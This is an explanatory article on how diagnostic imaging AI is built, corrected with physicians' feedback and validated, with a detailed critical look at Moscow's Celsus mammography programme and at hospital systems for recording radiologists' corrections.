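# Physician feedback and specialist confirmation in diagnostic AI

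## How diagnostic algorithms are built, corrected and checked

Diagnostic AI is software that uses a trained model to detect disease, classify it or estimate its probability from patient data. Most of it reads medical images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 692 AI-enabled devices by the end of July 2023, and more than 75% of them were for radiology (Hill, 2024, *AI in imaging*). *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reports that the FDA's list had grown to 1,016 devices by March 2025.

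Physician feedback consists of doctors' responses to a diagnostic algorithm's output, which developers can record and use to assess or change the algorithm. In specialist confirmation, doctors qualified in the field review individual results and accept, change or reject each one before anyone acts on it. One radiologist often does both with the same click, so an error the radiologist misses can become a training example from which the next version of the algorithm learns the wrong answer.

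### One mammogram, from the X-ray machine to the cancer registry

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran 22,673 mammograms from the breast screening programme of the Swiss canton of St. Gallen through ProFound AI, a commercial algorithm. The images came from Siemens, Philips and GE machines. The algorithm gives each mammogram a case score from 0 to 100, which expresses its certainty that the images show a cancer. Unlike a radiologist, it cannot compare them with the woman's earlier mammograms. Half of the mammograms scored 7 or less. Somebody has to set a threshold score, and the algorithm flags every mammogram that reaches it.

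Two radiologists also read the images. If either sees something abnormal, a consensus conference discusses the case, which happened with 6.3% of the mammograms. The programme recalled 706 women, or 3.1%, for further tests, and 115 of them had breast cancer. A woman whose mammogram looks normal gets a clear result, and whether it was correct becomes known only later, if at all. Blum and colleagues linked the screening records to the regional cancer registry and found 15 more women who were diagnosed in the year after screening.

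The researchers computed the scores after the radiologists in St. Gallen had finished reading, so the scores could not influence them. The software is intended to display the score while the radiologist is reading.

### Training, retraining and drift

Developers train this kind of algorithm on images, each labeled with the diagnosis or outcome of the case. They adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Hill explains that experts often make the labels by hand, for example by tracing the edge of a heart chamber on an ultrasound scan. Other labels come from outside the image, such as a record of how fast the patient's disease progressed.

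Developers then measure the model's accuracy on test data, which must not include any cases used in training. Well-labelled images are scarce, so many developers use cross-validation as a short cut. They divide one dataset into *k* equal parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until they have tested on every part. The model is always tested on cases left out of its training, but those cases come from the same hospitals as the training cases. Hill cites a systematic review in which studies with independent test data reported much lower accuracy.

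Any such measurement needs a reference standard. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 defines this as the "best available representative truth" about each patient's condition. For a mammogram, it can be a biopsy or a follow-up period without cancer. For a chest X-ray, it can be a CT scan from the same day. Where nothing better exists, it is the agreement of several experts.

Most algorithms on the market are locked. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. It stays the same until the manufacturer releases a new version. An early FDA discussion paper noted that the agency had typically cleared only locked algorithms up to then. A continuously learning algorithm retrains itself on cases from clinical use. This could steadily improve its performance, but Hill points out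 that it needs safeguards because an algorithm can also get better at producing wrong answers. Hill adds that such systems are much further from routine practice.

Manufacturers usually update a diagnostic model by retraining all or part of it on data gathered since the last version, then testing and releasing the result. A screening programme in Moscow updated its mammography algorithm in this way, using radiologists' feedback. Retraining can cause what computer scientists call catastrophic forgetting, in which a model updated on recent cases becomes less accurate for a rare disease or a small group of patients that the older data covered.

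The main reason to retrain a model is drift, a change in patients, equipment or practice that can make the model less accurate over time. Guan and colleagues classify drift by which probability changes, where *X* is the patient data and *Y* is the diagnosis. In covariate shift, the mix of patients *P(X)* changes, as when a hospital applies a model trained on the elderly to younger people. In label shift, the frequency of the disease *P(Y)* changes, as in an outbreak. In concept shift, the link between data and diagnosis *P(Y|X)* changes, for instance because new clinical guidelines attach a different diagnosis to the same findings. Drift can be hard to notice. Guan and colleagues describe seven models for acute kidney injury that kept ranking patients correctly for nine years while their predicted probabilities moved away from the real rates.

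### Counting the errors in 1,000 cases

*Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* (Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues, 2026) tested the commercial algorithm Transpara Detection on Swedish mammograms and reported its accuracy at two thresholds. The table applies these rates to an imaginary group of 1,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer.

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
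|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer, flagged | 71 | 81 |
| Women with cancer, missed | 29 | 19 |
| Healthy women, flagged | 26 | 90 |
| Healthy women, cleared | 874 | 810 |
| Sensitivity | 71% | 81% |
| Specificity | 97% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 3% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test flags, here 71 out of 100 at the higher threshold and 81 at the lower one. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears, here 874 out of 900 at the higher threshold and 810 at the lower one. The false positive rate is one minus specificity. Lowering the threshold finds ten more cancers but produces 64 more false alarms.

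The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. If 100 women have cancer and 900 do not, there are 90,000 possible pairs of one woman with cancer and one without. An AUC of 0.92 means that the woman with cancer has the higher score in about 82,800 of those pairs. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it stays the same wherever a clinic sets the threshold for a positive result. Two clinics can therefore run the same algorithm, with the same AUC, and make quite different mistakes because they use different thresholds.

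Real screening also produces more false alarms per detected cancer than the table shows, because cancer is rarer. St. Gallen had fewer than six cancers per 1,000 mammograms. At the lenient threshold's rates, roughly 99 healthy women would be flagged for every five with cancer. Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds that maximised the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The index weights a percentage point of each measure equally, but in a population like St. Gallen's, one point of specificity affects about ten women per 1,000, while one point of sensitivity affects one cancer per roughly 17,000 women. Whether that trade-off is fair is a medical judgement that no accuracy measure can settle.

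Measured sensitivity also depends on whether researchers count breasts or individual lesions, because a reader can recall the correct breast and still overlook the tumour in it. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, the average human reader had a sensitivity of 87.5% per breast and 83.2% per lesion.

### Four kinds of feedback

The quickest feedback a doctor can give is a click to agree or disagree. This fits into routine reading, but a developer can learn little from it. A "disagree" on a flagged mammogram may mean that the radiologist saw nothing, a harmless cyst, or a cancer in the other breast.

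Correcting a finding gives the developer more information but takes more of the radiologist's time. When the radiologist deletes a false mark, redraws an outline or rewrites a sentence, the developer gets a new label that records what the finding is and where it is. One way to reduce this work is active learning, in which software selects only the cases where the model is least certain for doctors to label. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes this as promising for routine practice, but warns that radiologists label the same thing differently, which can make the data less reliable.

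Expert adjudication deals with that variation by having several specialists judge the same case and settling their disagreements with a fixed rule. Five experts labelled each of the 1,345 eye photographs in Chákṣu, a public dataset for glaucoma, and its users can merge the five labels by majority, average or a more elaborate statistical method. If a manufacturer's reference standard rests on clinicians' opinions, the FDA wants to know how many clinicians took part, their qualifications, what information they had and how much they disagreed. It recommends that those who label the data do so without knowing one another's answers.

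Later outcomes, such as biopsy results or cancer registry entries, come closest to the truth but take the longest to obtain. Blum and colleagues could count only cancers from the first year after screening because the second year's records were incomplete. A woman has a biopsy only if somebody suspected cancer, so evidence about flagged cases arrives within weeks, while evidence about missed ones takes months or years.

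### Four roles for the algorithm

The value of a doctor's agreement with an algorithm depends on where the algorithm is used in the workflow. As a second reader, the algorithm assesses a case that a radiologist has judged independently, so any agreement comes from two separate readings of the image. In one version, the algorithm's reading counts only when it matches the first radiologist's, and a second human reads the remaining cases. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a simulation of this approach on more than 280,000 mammograms, which found that it could remove up to 87% of second human readings.

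The order reverses when the algorithm reads first and a specialist confirms its result, for example by checking and signing a report it drafted. The specialist then knows the proposed answer before looking. A triage tool only reorders the queue, moving suspected emergencies to the front, and the doctor still does the reading. At one hospital, this cut the average wait for a report from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes for CT scans that showed a blood clot in the lung. Cases that the tool wrongly ranks low may wait longer than before.

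In autonomous reporting, the AI result is issued as the final report without a doctor reading that case. The FDA glossary gives the example of a product that identifies normal X-rays and writes their reports by itself. Nobody clicks a response, corrects the result or adjudicates it, so the later outcome is the only feedback unless someone audits a sample.

Specialist confirmation works only if the doctor is willing to overrule the algorithm. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own evidence should lead to a different conclusion, and reader experiments have measured how often specialists show it. The opposite, distrust of good advice, is called algorithmic aversion. Automation bias also damages the feedback, because a doctor who accepts a wrong result creates a wrong label. Using that label to train or test the same algorithm causes label contamination.

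### The errors that confirmation is meant to stop

An algorithm misses a case when it fails to detect disease that is present. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five report-writing models on the chest X-rays of 478 emergency patients, using same-day CT as the reference standard. One model, Lingshu, missed all nine cases of pneumothorax, a leak of air that can collapse the lung. None of the five found any of the ten cases of miliary nodules, tiny spots scattered through the lungs, though these may not show on a plain X-ray.

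False alarms are more common than missed diagnoses and each does less harm, but they take up doctors' time and frighten patients. The algorithm in St. Gallen, using the same threshold for every machine, flagged 18.6% of mammograms, about 4,200, to catch 109 cancers.

Other errors occur when an algorithm is used on equipment or patients unlike those it trained on. At that threshold, its sensitivity was 90.5% on Siemens machines and 65.7% on Philips machines. According to an executive of the manufacturer, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic devices. Blum and colleagues suspect that this caused the gap, though they could not rule out differences in image processing. Only 35 of the cancers were on Philips images, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The difference in scores is less doubtful, as screen-detected cancers had a median score of 75 on Siemens and 28 on Philips.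 Setting a separate threshold for each machine raised sensitivity on Philips to 77.1%, still well short of the 94.3% that radiologists had achieved on those images without AI. It also meant that the same score had to be interpreted differently on each machine. A score of 20 is above the best threshold for Philips (16) but below the one for Siemens (37), so a radiologist used to Siemens scores might dismiss a Philips cancer. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a similar pattern with patients, citing a large study in which chest X-ray models systematically underdiagnosed disease in women and in Black patients.

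An algorithm can also reach the right answer from the wrong part of the image. Doctors treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, and a model may learn to detect the drain. It will then do well on patients who have already been treated but badly on those who still need treatment. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, blacked out the whole rectangle around the lungs and trained a model on what remained. It still detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a simple formula based on birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. Other diseases in the image can mislead a model in the same way. When Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, used an image generator to add a single disease to normal chest X-rays, current models also changed their predictions for unrelated diseases.

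Models that write text can invent findings. In the emergency-department comparison, between 0.3% and 17.4% of reports, depending on the model, contained something that a single frontal X-ray could not have shown, such as a comparison with an earlier scan the model had never received. *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark for chest X-ray models, found that they most often make up common findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and tend to leave out rare ones, including 75.0% of fractures. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked the leading models of 2025 about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Their answers to medical questions leaned towards disease, so a model could report a melanoma when a skin photograph had failed to upload.

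### A doctor's opinion and the true diagnosis

Specialists also make mistakes. When three chest radiologists graded the emergency-department reports without knowing who or what had written them, they found an unacceptable and clinically significant miss in 13.9% of their ratings of radiologists' reports, against 5.3% for the best model, AIRead. The comparison may overstate the software's advantage, because two of the researchers work for the company that makes AIRead and a doctors' strike had overloaded the hospital's radiologists for part of the period. Even so, a developer who used the radiologists' reports as labels would copy many of their misses. Radiologists also raise false alarms. Further tests found no cancer in 591 of the 706 women whom the St. Gallen radiologists recalled.

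The Swedish mammograms show how much this affects feedback. They came from a group that included 741 women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Double reading by radiologists caught 524 of these cancers, and the other 217 were diagnosed later, after a clear screening result. Some of the 217 were probably not visible at screening or had not yet begun to grow. But Transpara Detection flagged 89 of them at its lenient threshold. A false positive rate of 10% would have flagged about 22 by chance, so many of the missed cancers must have left some trace in the image.

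If the radiologists had seen those 89 flags on the day and clicked "disagree", they would have been giving their honest specialist opinion and been wrong every time. A developer who retrained the algorithm on those clicks would have taught it to stop flagging cancers that it had found and the doctors had not. A test that counted only the cancers the radiologists caught would not have shown the damage. By that measure, the algorithm's sensitivity was 98% (512 of 524), compared with 81% for all the cancers that Wang and colleagues could trace.

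## The Moscow mammography programme: an algorithm updated with radiologists' feedback

In Moscow, the developer of a mammography algorithm in daily use received feedback that radiologists gave by clicking. The city's health department launched the Moscow Computer Vision Experiment in 2020 to test whether commercial image-reading software could help its radiologists. Moscow's clinics already shared one digital archive, so a company could connect its software once and receive images from the whole city. The archive connected about 2,000 imaging machines, according to *PhthisisBioMed Artificial Medical Intelligence*, a paper on one of the chest X-ray programs. *Moscow experiment on computer vision in radiology* reports that ten services analysed more than 497,000 examinations in the first four months.

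One of the algorithms was Celsus Mammography, which marks suspicious areas and gives each breast a score from 0 to 1. Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, followed it through two years and nine months of testing. Its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.91, which they credit to collaboration between developers, testers and radiologists. Most of the research team work for the centre that runs the Experiment, and two work for Celsus. Their account is unusually open about individual versions, including one that did worse than its predecessor on some measures, but it is much weaker as evidence that feedback caused the gain.

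### What the developer received at each stage

The first stage, functional testing, used only four mammograms. A radiologist ran them through version 0.14.0 and compared the output with the city's published requirements. The output lacked a "For research purposes only" label and marked findings in colour, which is hard to see on the monochrome monitors used for mammography. The developer corrected both faults after receiving a report on them.

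The next stage, calibration testing, measured accuracy on 100 mammograms from eight Moscow facilities, half with pathology and half without. Two radiologists with access to each woman's records and earlier mammograms had agreed on the labels, and tissue samples confirmed the malignant cases. To pass, the algorithm needed an AUC of at least 0.81, the lower end of the estimated range for radiologists, and no result more than 10% below what the developer had claimed. The developer received the results, with recommendations if the algorithm had failed.

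Once Celsus had passed, it processed about 593,000 mammograms from 112 facilities between March 2021 and December 2022, analysing each one before a radiologist read it. The testers counted technical defects, cases where the software returned nothing or analysed only some of the four images. The average defect rate fell from 9.0% to 1.0%, with spikes in months 12 and 19. Better software explains only part of the drop, because some defects came from badly configured X-ray machines, technicians' settings and faults in the city's archive.

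An expert radiologist also reviewed a random sample of 20 mammograms a month in 2021 and 80 a month in 2022. At first the expert only commented on screenshots, but from 2022 scored both the position of the marks and the written interpretation: 1 for full agreement, 0.5 if the algorithm had found only some of the abnormalities, 0.25 for a false alarm and 0 for a miss. The average rose from 63.4% to 72.0%. The developer received the technical and clinical reports at the end of every month.

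Radiologists who used Celsus in their daily work could press one button to agree with its output or another to disagree. Thirty-three of them volunteered 8,406 responses, of which 1,745 (20.8%) were disagreements, which also went to the developer. The responses covered at most 1.4% of the mammograms processed. The 79.2% agreement rate does not measure the algorithm's accuracy, because the radiologists chose which cases to respond to and could see its output while reading the mammograms.

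### Five versions of Celsus

Vasilev and colleagues tested five versions on 100 mammograms each time.

| Version | When | AUC | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14.0 | Before clinical use | 0.73 | 73% | 62% | 84% |
| 0.15.0 | After a month of changes | 0.81 | 76% | 68% | 84% |
| 0.16.0 | Month 9 of clinical use | 0.91 | 85% | 84% | 86% |
| 0.17.0 | Month 15 of clinical use | 0.94 | 85% | 92% | 78% |
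| 0.18.0 | Before January 2023 | 0.91 | 89% | 85% | 93% |

The study's abstract gives the starting accuracy as 77%, but the table in the paper gives 73%. The table must be right, because when half the cases are abnormal, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and the average of 62% and 84% is 73%. The abstract's error makes the improvement look smaller than it was.

Version 0.14.0 failed, with a sensitivity of 62%, below the 72% the developer had claimed. Over the next month the developer enlarged the training set, changed how the software prepares images, added a component that judges image quality, and replaced the part of the network that extracts visual features. Version 0.15.0 found three more of the 50 abnormal cases and barely reached the required AUC.

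At radiologists' request, version 0.16.0 added labels for fibrocystic changes, which are benign, and sorted its results into the BI-RADS categories that radiologists use in their own reports. Category 1 is a normal mammogram, 2 a benign finding, 3 probably benign, 4 suspicious and 5 highly suggestive of cancer. The release also had more training data and a new method of training the model that estimates the probability of disease. The AUC rose by 0.10, the largest increase in the series.

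Version 0.17.0 could also report inverted nipples and skin thickening, grade image quality and name the breast quadrant containing a finding. The developer again enlarged the training set, and this time also changed the detection network. The new version found 46 of the 50 abnormal cases, four more than before, but flagged 11 of the 50 normal ones, up from seven.

Version 0.18.0 reversed this shift, with fewer false alarms and more misses. The study lists no changes for this version. A different threshold would explain much of the reversal, though not the small drop in AUC. Moscow adopted this version in January 2023, when its compulsory health insurance began paying for AI readings of mammograms.

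Celsus had to repeat the calibration test after any change to its architecture. When a coding error was fixed, the testers kept monitoring it without repeating the test.

### Did the feedback make it more accurate?

Radiologists' requests changed what Celsus reports. Vasilev and colleagues say these requests led to the fibrocystic class and the BI-RADS categories. They name no source for the additions in version 0.17.0, although inverted nipples and breast quadrants are the sort of thing a radiologist would ask for.

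It is harder to show that these requests made the algorithm more accurate. They may have helped a little, since a model that learns to recognise fibrocystic changes might stop mistaking them for tumours. But in the same release the developer also changed the training data and the way the model estimates probability, and nobody tested the changes separately. Any of them could explain the rise from 0.81 to 0.91.

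The timing also weakens the claim, because 0.08 of the total 0.18 rise in AUC came before Celsus had analysed any mammograms in clinical use. Until then, the only physician feedback was the functional tester's report about a missing label and coloured marks, and fixing those cannot have changed the scores. But Celsus had also failed an accuracy test. In written comments to the researchers, the developer mostly said that testing by an outside body had motivated it to improve the product. If so, the test may have mattered more than the radiologists' feedback.

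There was also no comparison group. A developer that kept adding training images would probably have improved the algorithm without the radiologists' feedback. To isolate the effect of the feedback, the researchers would have needed to retrain two copies of version 0.15.0 on the same images in the same way, with feedback available for only one of them. The published account of the updates does not link any retraining to the radiologists' feedback.

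The study also did not collect cancer outcomes, such as how many cancers the programme detected, how many women it recalled, or how many cancers appeared between screenings. The 593,000 mammograms show that the software ran more reliably, but they cannot show whether it found more cancers, because the monitoring treated the radiologist's conclusion as correct. All the evidence on accuracy comes from the sets of 100.

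### The same hundred mammograms

A test on 100 cases can detect a large improvement but cannot reliably detect small changes. Between versions 0.14.0 and 0.17.0, the number of abnormal cases found rose from 31 to 46 out of 50, which is too large a rise to be due to chance. When the Moscow group later tested a rival product on a set of the same size, it measured a sensitivity of 88%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78% to 98%. Given that much uncertainty, the drop in Celsus's sensitivity from 92% to 85% may be due to chance.

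The testers very probably used the same mammograms repeatedly. The Celsus study describes only one calibration set. In *Comparison of artificial intelligence (AI) services for Breast Imaging-Reporting and Data System* (February 2026), Vasilev, Mayorova and colleagues write that the calibration tests for Celsus and two rival services used "the same 100 mammograms".

The fifth Celsus test may have used a slightly different test set from the first four. In a set of 50 abnormal and 50 normal cases, each case changes sensitivity or specificity by two percentage points, so sensitivity can be 84% or 86% but never 85%. The results of the first four tests fit such a set. The fifth test's results fit a set of 46 abnormal and 54 normal cases, which suggests that the testers had replaced or relabelled some mammograms. If so, the headline rise from 0.73 to 0.91 is between results from two slightly different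 test sets.

Reusing a test set ensures that a better score comes from changes in the software rather than from easier patients. But the developer also learns from each report how well the latest changes worked on those cases. After several rounds, the developer may have kept changes that help only with these 100 mammograms. This can happen without anyone cheating or seeing the images. The testers also chose the best threshold on the same cases they used to measure sensitivity and specificity, which inflates both.

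The Celsus study says the set is publicly available, while the 2026 comparison calls it closed. If it was public during the tests, the developer could have trained on it, though there is no sign that it did.

Results on other mammograms are weaker. The 2026 comparison covered about 81,600 routine screening mammograms, each read by one of the three products, with the radiologists' reports as the reference standard. The products flagged 63%, 78% and 68% of the mammograms that radiologists had placed in BI-RADS 4 or 5. The paper lists these figures under specificity because its tables treat a normal mammogram as the positive result. The paper does not link these figures to named products, so any of the three could be Celsus's. Some of the radiologists' reports will have been wrong, but all three figures are below the 85% that Celsus had reached in its last calibration test.

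Azaryan, Khrustacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Agreement of AI Services Among Themselves and with Medical Expert*, tested the same three products on 99 randomly selected mammograms that an expert had graded. They chose these products for their clinical scores, which were the highest in the Experiment. Sensitivity for BI-RADS 4 and 5 ranged from 33% to 88%. The lowest and highest figures are unreliable because a random sample of 99 contains few suspicious cases, but a high score from a reviewing radiologist evidently did not guarantee high sensitivity.

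### Advice or a pass mark?

In the Celsus study, Vasilev and colleagues treated the expert's scores and the users' clicks as recommendations, so neither could make the algorithm fail the evaluation. They explain that they did this because a radiologist's view is subjective and calibration testing was their main measure of accuracy.

Their own data show why this was sensible. The expert's scores for the algorithm dipped in months 15 and 16, which the researchers attribute to staff turnover because a new radiologist took over the reviews in month 15. But version 0.17.0 was also introduced that month. It had raised more false alarms than its predecessor in the calibration test, and the reviewer deducted points for each false alarm. With only one reviewer at a time, the scores can't show whether the new expert was stricter or the new version was worse on ordinary mammograms. The researchers could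 have distinguished between these explanations by having both experts grade the same 80 mammograms.

The scores also cannot show whether the release with the radiologists' requests was better than the one before, because scoring began in 2022, after version 0.16.0 was already in use.

In August 2026 the group published a similar study of a second product, Third Opinion (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, *Implementation of an artificial intelligence-based system for mammography*). This time a product needed a score above 80% from the expert for routine use. Third Opinion finished at 80.4%, while Celsus, which Moscow had adopted at 72.0%, would have failed. The researchers also stopped counting ordinary users' opinions, which they considered too subjective to measure accuracy.

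During nine months of insured use, an expert reviewed the rare mammograms on which Third Opinion and the reporting radiologist had assigned critically different BI-RADS categories. On average, the expert agreed with the radiologist in 49.9% of these cases and with the algorithm in 32.2%. If a developer had used the radiologist's answers as training labels for these cases, about half the labels would have been wrong by the expert's standard. The expert could also be wrong, and the study had no biopsy results to check these cases against.

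Third Opinion's calibration results also went up and down. Its AUC over seven tests was 0.83, 0.78, 0.84, 0.89, 0.89, 0.87 and 0.92. The drop from 0.89 to 0.87 followed an update, and sensitivity fell from 90% to 81% at the same time. With 100 cases this could be chance, but the programme could detect the drop only because it retested the software after the update. The researchers concede that they cannot separate the effect of the updates from changes in patients and working practices. That caveat matters most for the monitoring in clinics, because the calibration set is fixed. For the calibration results, it remains unclear which changes to the software helped and whether any of them came from radiologists' feedback.

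### From a second reader to a report nobody reads

Moscow has also tested whether the software could clear normal mammograms without a radiologist. For *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting the results of preventive radiological studies* (2024), Vasilev, Arzamasov and colleagues asked the developers of Celsus and the two rival products to set their thresholds for 100% sensitivity, however many false alarms this caused. The products then sorted 82,372 mammograms from 2023 into normal and not normal. Radiologists read the same mammograms without seeing the software's results.

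The software classified 12,913 mammograms as normal, and the radiologists disagreed on 148 of them. An expert agreed with the software in 61 of these cases and with the radiologist in 87. Of the software's 87 errors, 22 were clinically significant, meaning that the expert rated them BI-RADS 4 or higher. The researchers report this as 0.02% of all the mammograms, but most of those would have gone to a radiologist anyway. Among the mammograms that the software would have cleared alone, the rate was 0.17%, or about one in 590. This count excludes cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed, because the expert saw only the disputed cases.

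Radiologists in Moscow still read mammograms after the AI has read them, according to a glowing account of the programme in HealthManagement (2026). Since May 2024, software has sorted the city's chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, and normal reports now go straight into the patient's record without specialist confirmation. Radiologists read only the abnormal X-rays, so they give the developer no feedback on the rest.

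HealthManagement puts the accuracy of a normal result at close to 100%. In *The Feasibility of Double Automated Reading of Chest Radiographic Screening Results*, Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) give the numbers from a trial between May and September 2024, in which radiologists still reported the X-rays. Three products, one of them from Celsus, classified 315,491 of 575,549 X-rays as normal. Expert review found that 411 of these results were wrong, or about one in 770. Roughly 290 of the errors were clinically significant, mostly patches of infiltrated lung or small nodules, which can be signs of pneumonia, tuberculosis or cancer.

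The researchers then tried using a second algorithm in place of the second reader. They gave each of the 411 missed cases to a different product from the one that had missed it. One product received 53 cases and also classified all of them as normal. Another received 358 and flagged about 36% as abnormal. Bazhin and colleagues conclude that present technology cannot sort cases without error. They still recommend using two products, and want contracts that let the city suspend a supplier whose software gets worse.

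## Recording doctors' corrections during routine reading

In the Moscow study, nobody can trace a change in the model to a doctor's correction. To do that, a developer needs a system that sends corrections from the doctor's screen to the training data and records who corrected what. Between 2020 and 2022, three American teams published designs for such a system, two for radiology and one for skin biopsies.

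### Three early designs

Dikici, Bigelow and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating AI into radiology workflow*, set out three levels for introducing an algorithm at Ohio State University. Their example was a model that finds brain metastases (tumours that have spread from elsewhere in the body) on MRI scans. At the research level, a radiologist sends a scan to the model and views the result in a separate archive, so nothing enters the patient's record. At the production level, scans go to the model automatically and its marks appear in the radiologist's usual viewer, but the radiologist cannot correct them. The feedback level adds an editing tool, a database of marks and a training server.

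If the model circles a blood vessel by mistake, the radiologist opens the editing tool and deletes the circle, and the tool saves the corrected marks in the database. At set intervals, the training server collects new scans from the hospital's archive and their marks from the database, retrains the model and installs the new version. Because review is optional, the database can also hold marks that no doctor has checked. The server would have to leave those out, or it would train the next version on the previous version's unverified output.

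Dikici and colleagues simulated deployment by training a model on three sets of annotated scans of increasing size. With sensitivity held at 90%, false positives fell from 14.2 to 9.12 per patient as the number of scans grew from 93 to 217. The first 62 extra scans removed 4.4 false positives per patient, and the next 62 removed only 0.7. *Physician-in-the-Loop Active Learning in Radiology Artificial Intelligence Workflows* (Luo, Yousefirizi and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a case of radiologists' feedback reducing false positives. That overstates the result, because the model improved with more labelled scans, as most models do, and the study did not test whether corrections made during a working day are as good as labels made for research.

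Two of the Ohio State researchers later worked on a system at the Mayo Clinic in Florida that did receive corrections. In *Pre-deployment assessment of an AI model to assist radiologists* (2022), White, Demirer and colleagues tested a model that finds small implanted devices, such as wireless pacemakers, on chest X-rays. Some of these devices are unsafe in an MRI scanner, and others need a cardiologist's attention before the scan. The model draws a box around each suspected device and labels it with the device type. The radiologist clicks the box to accept it, chooses another name from a list to correct the label, or ignores the box if no device is there. A database stores the model's answer and the radiologist's response.

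In a trial on 150 X-rays, nine of the 101 devices belonged to three types that regulators had approved only in 2020 and that were missing from the model's training data. The model detected all nine but misidentified their types. An expert's corrections alerted the team to the new types, but nine examples are too few to train on, so the team searched more recent X-rays for others. It added 351 X-rays, most of them from this search, to the old training data and retrained the model to recognise 12 types instead of nine.

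The new version correctly named 96 of 101 devices on another 100 X-rays. White and colleagues write that it made only one error on the 14 devices of the new types, but their table shows two, both on the same type. Another weakness is that one radiologist supplied both the training labels and the corrections, and could see the model's answers on the screen while judging them in the second trial. The database also counts an ignored box as a rejected one, so its records don't show whether the radiologist dismissed a false mark or never looked at it.

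The third design handles disagreement more carefully. *High-fidelity detection, subtyping, and localization of five skin neoplasms* (Requa, Godard and colleagues, 2022) describes Mihm, PathologyWatch's model for finding five kinds of skin lesion in scanned biopsy slides. The dermatopathologist, a specialist in skin biopsies, sees the model's answer only after opening a menu. Once the case is closed, another pathologist can compare the diagnosis with the model's and record whether they differ, which was more accurate and whether the difference matters clinically. A program called AI Exporter then saves this review to a file, along with the model's prediction, both doctors' labels and a flag for each mismatch.

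False alarms become training data almost automatically, but misses take manual work. If Mihm reports a basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and the pathologist finds none, the software keeps the areas Mihm marked and labels them as not being that cancer. The next version then trains on the tissue that this version misclassified. If Mihm misses a carcinoma, there are no marked areas to relabel, so a person has to outline the tumour before the slide can be used for training.

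PathologyWatch drops any slide on which its two dermatopathologists disagree. This keeps doubtful labels out of the training set, but it also removes many of the hardest cases. Requa and colleagues cite agreement rates as low as 25% for melanocytic lesions, the group that includes moles and melanoma. Before release, each new version must do at least as well as the last on 3,821 slides from a month of routine work and on 250 selected slides, 50 of which are difficult cases or lookalikes. This test is much harder to pass by luck than Moscow's, which uses 100 mammograms.

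### What hospitals use now

The Mayo Clinic now runs 17 of its own imaging algorithms, more than 10,000 times a week in total. For four of the 17, radiologists have buttons to accept a result, send it for rework or reject it, according to Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) in *State of the AI*. For another four, imaging specialists check and correct the algorithm's outlines before a doctor uses them. Staff also review the results of the remaining nine, but no system formally records their responses.

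The redrawn outlines are the most useful corrections. For three algorithms, Mayo keeps the final human version to investigate errors and build a dataset for future models. This is more cautious than the Ohio State plan, in which a server would retrain the model at regular intervals and install the new version.

The buttons provide less information. A radiologist can use a result without pressing any of them, and a rejection often means only that the scan was too noisy to measure. One week, the count for a body composition algorithm rose sharply because a new user who wanted a different algorithm's results was clicking on the wrong ones, so those clicks did not reflect an opinion of the algorithm.

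Hospitals that buy their software need a common format for recording doctors' corrections. IHE, an international organisation that specifies how medical systems exchange data, released one for trial use in June 2025. *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) defines how to record that a person or a program has accepted or rejected an AI result, but it has no field for how serious the error was. It also does not cover how to ensure that the ratings are correct, and IHE warns that without such a process the ratings are of limited use for retraining.

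The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry gathers feedback without requiring radiologists to click anything. *Assess AI Ingest Specification Designed Document v3* (Bialecki, 2024) specifies that the registry collects the algorithm's results together with the final radiology reports and information about the physician who wrote each one. This method takes no extra time for radiologists and covers every case with a report. But if a radiologist has followed a wrong AI result, the report agrees with the algorithm, so the result appears to be correct.

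### Active learning

Active learning, which asks specialists to label only the cases where the model is least certain, works in a cycle:

1. The developer trains a first model on a small labelled set.
2. The model processes a large number of unlabelled cases, and the software ranks them by how uncertain the model is about each.
3. Experts label the cases at the top of the list.
4. The developer retrains the model, ideally on the old and new labels together to avoid catastrophic forgetting.
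5. The cycle repeats until accuracy stops rising or the labelling budget runs out.

Entropy is a common measure of uncertainty. If the model gives a probability *p* of disease, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It is 1 when *p* is 50%, 0.29 when *p* is 95% or 5%, and close to zero when *p* is near 0% or 100%. The experts therefore see the cases for which *p* is close to 50%.

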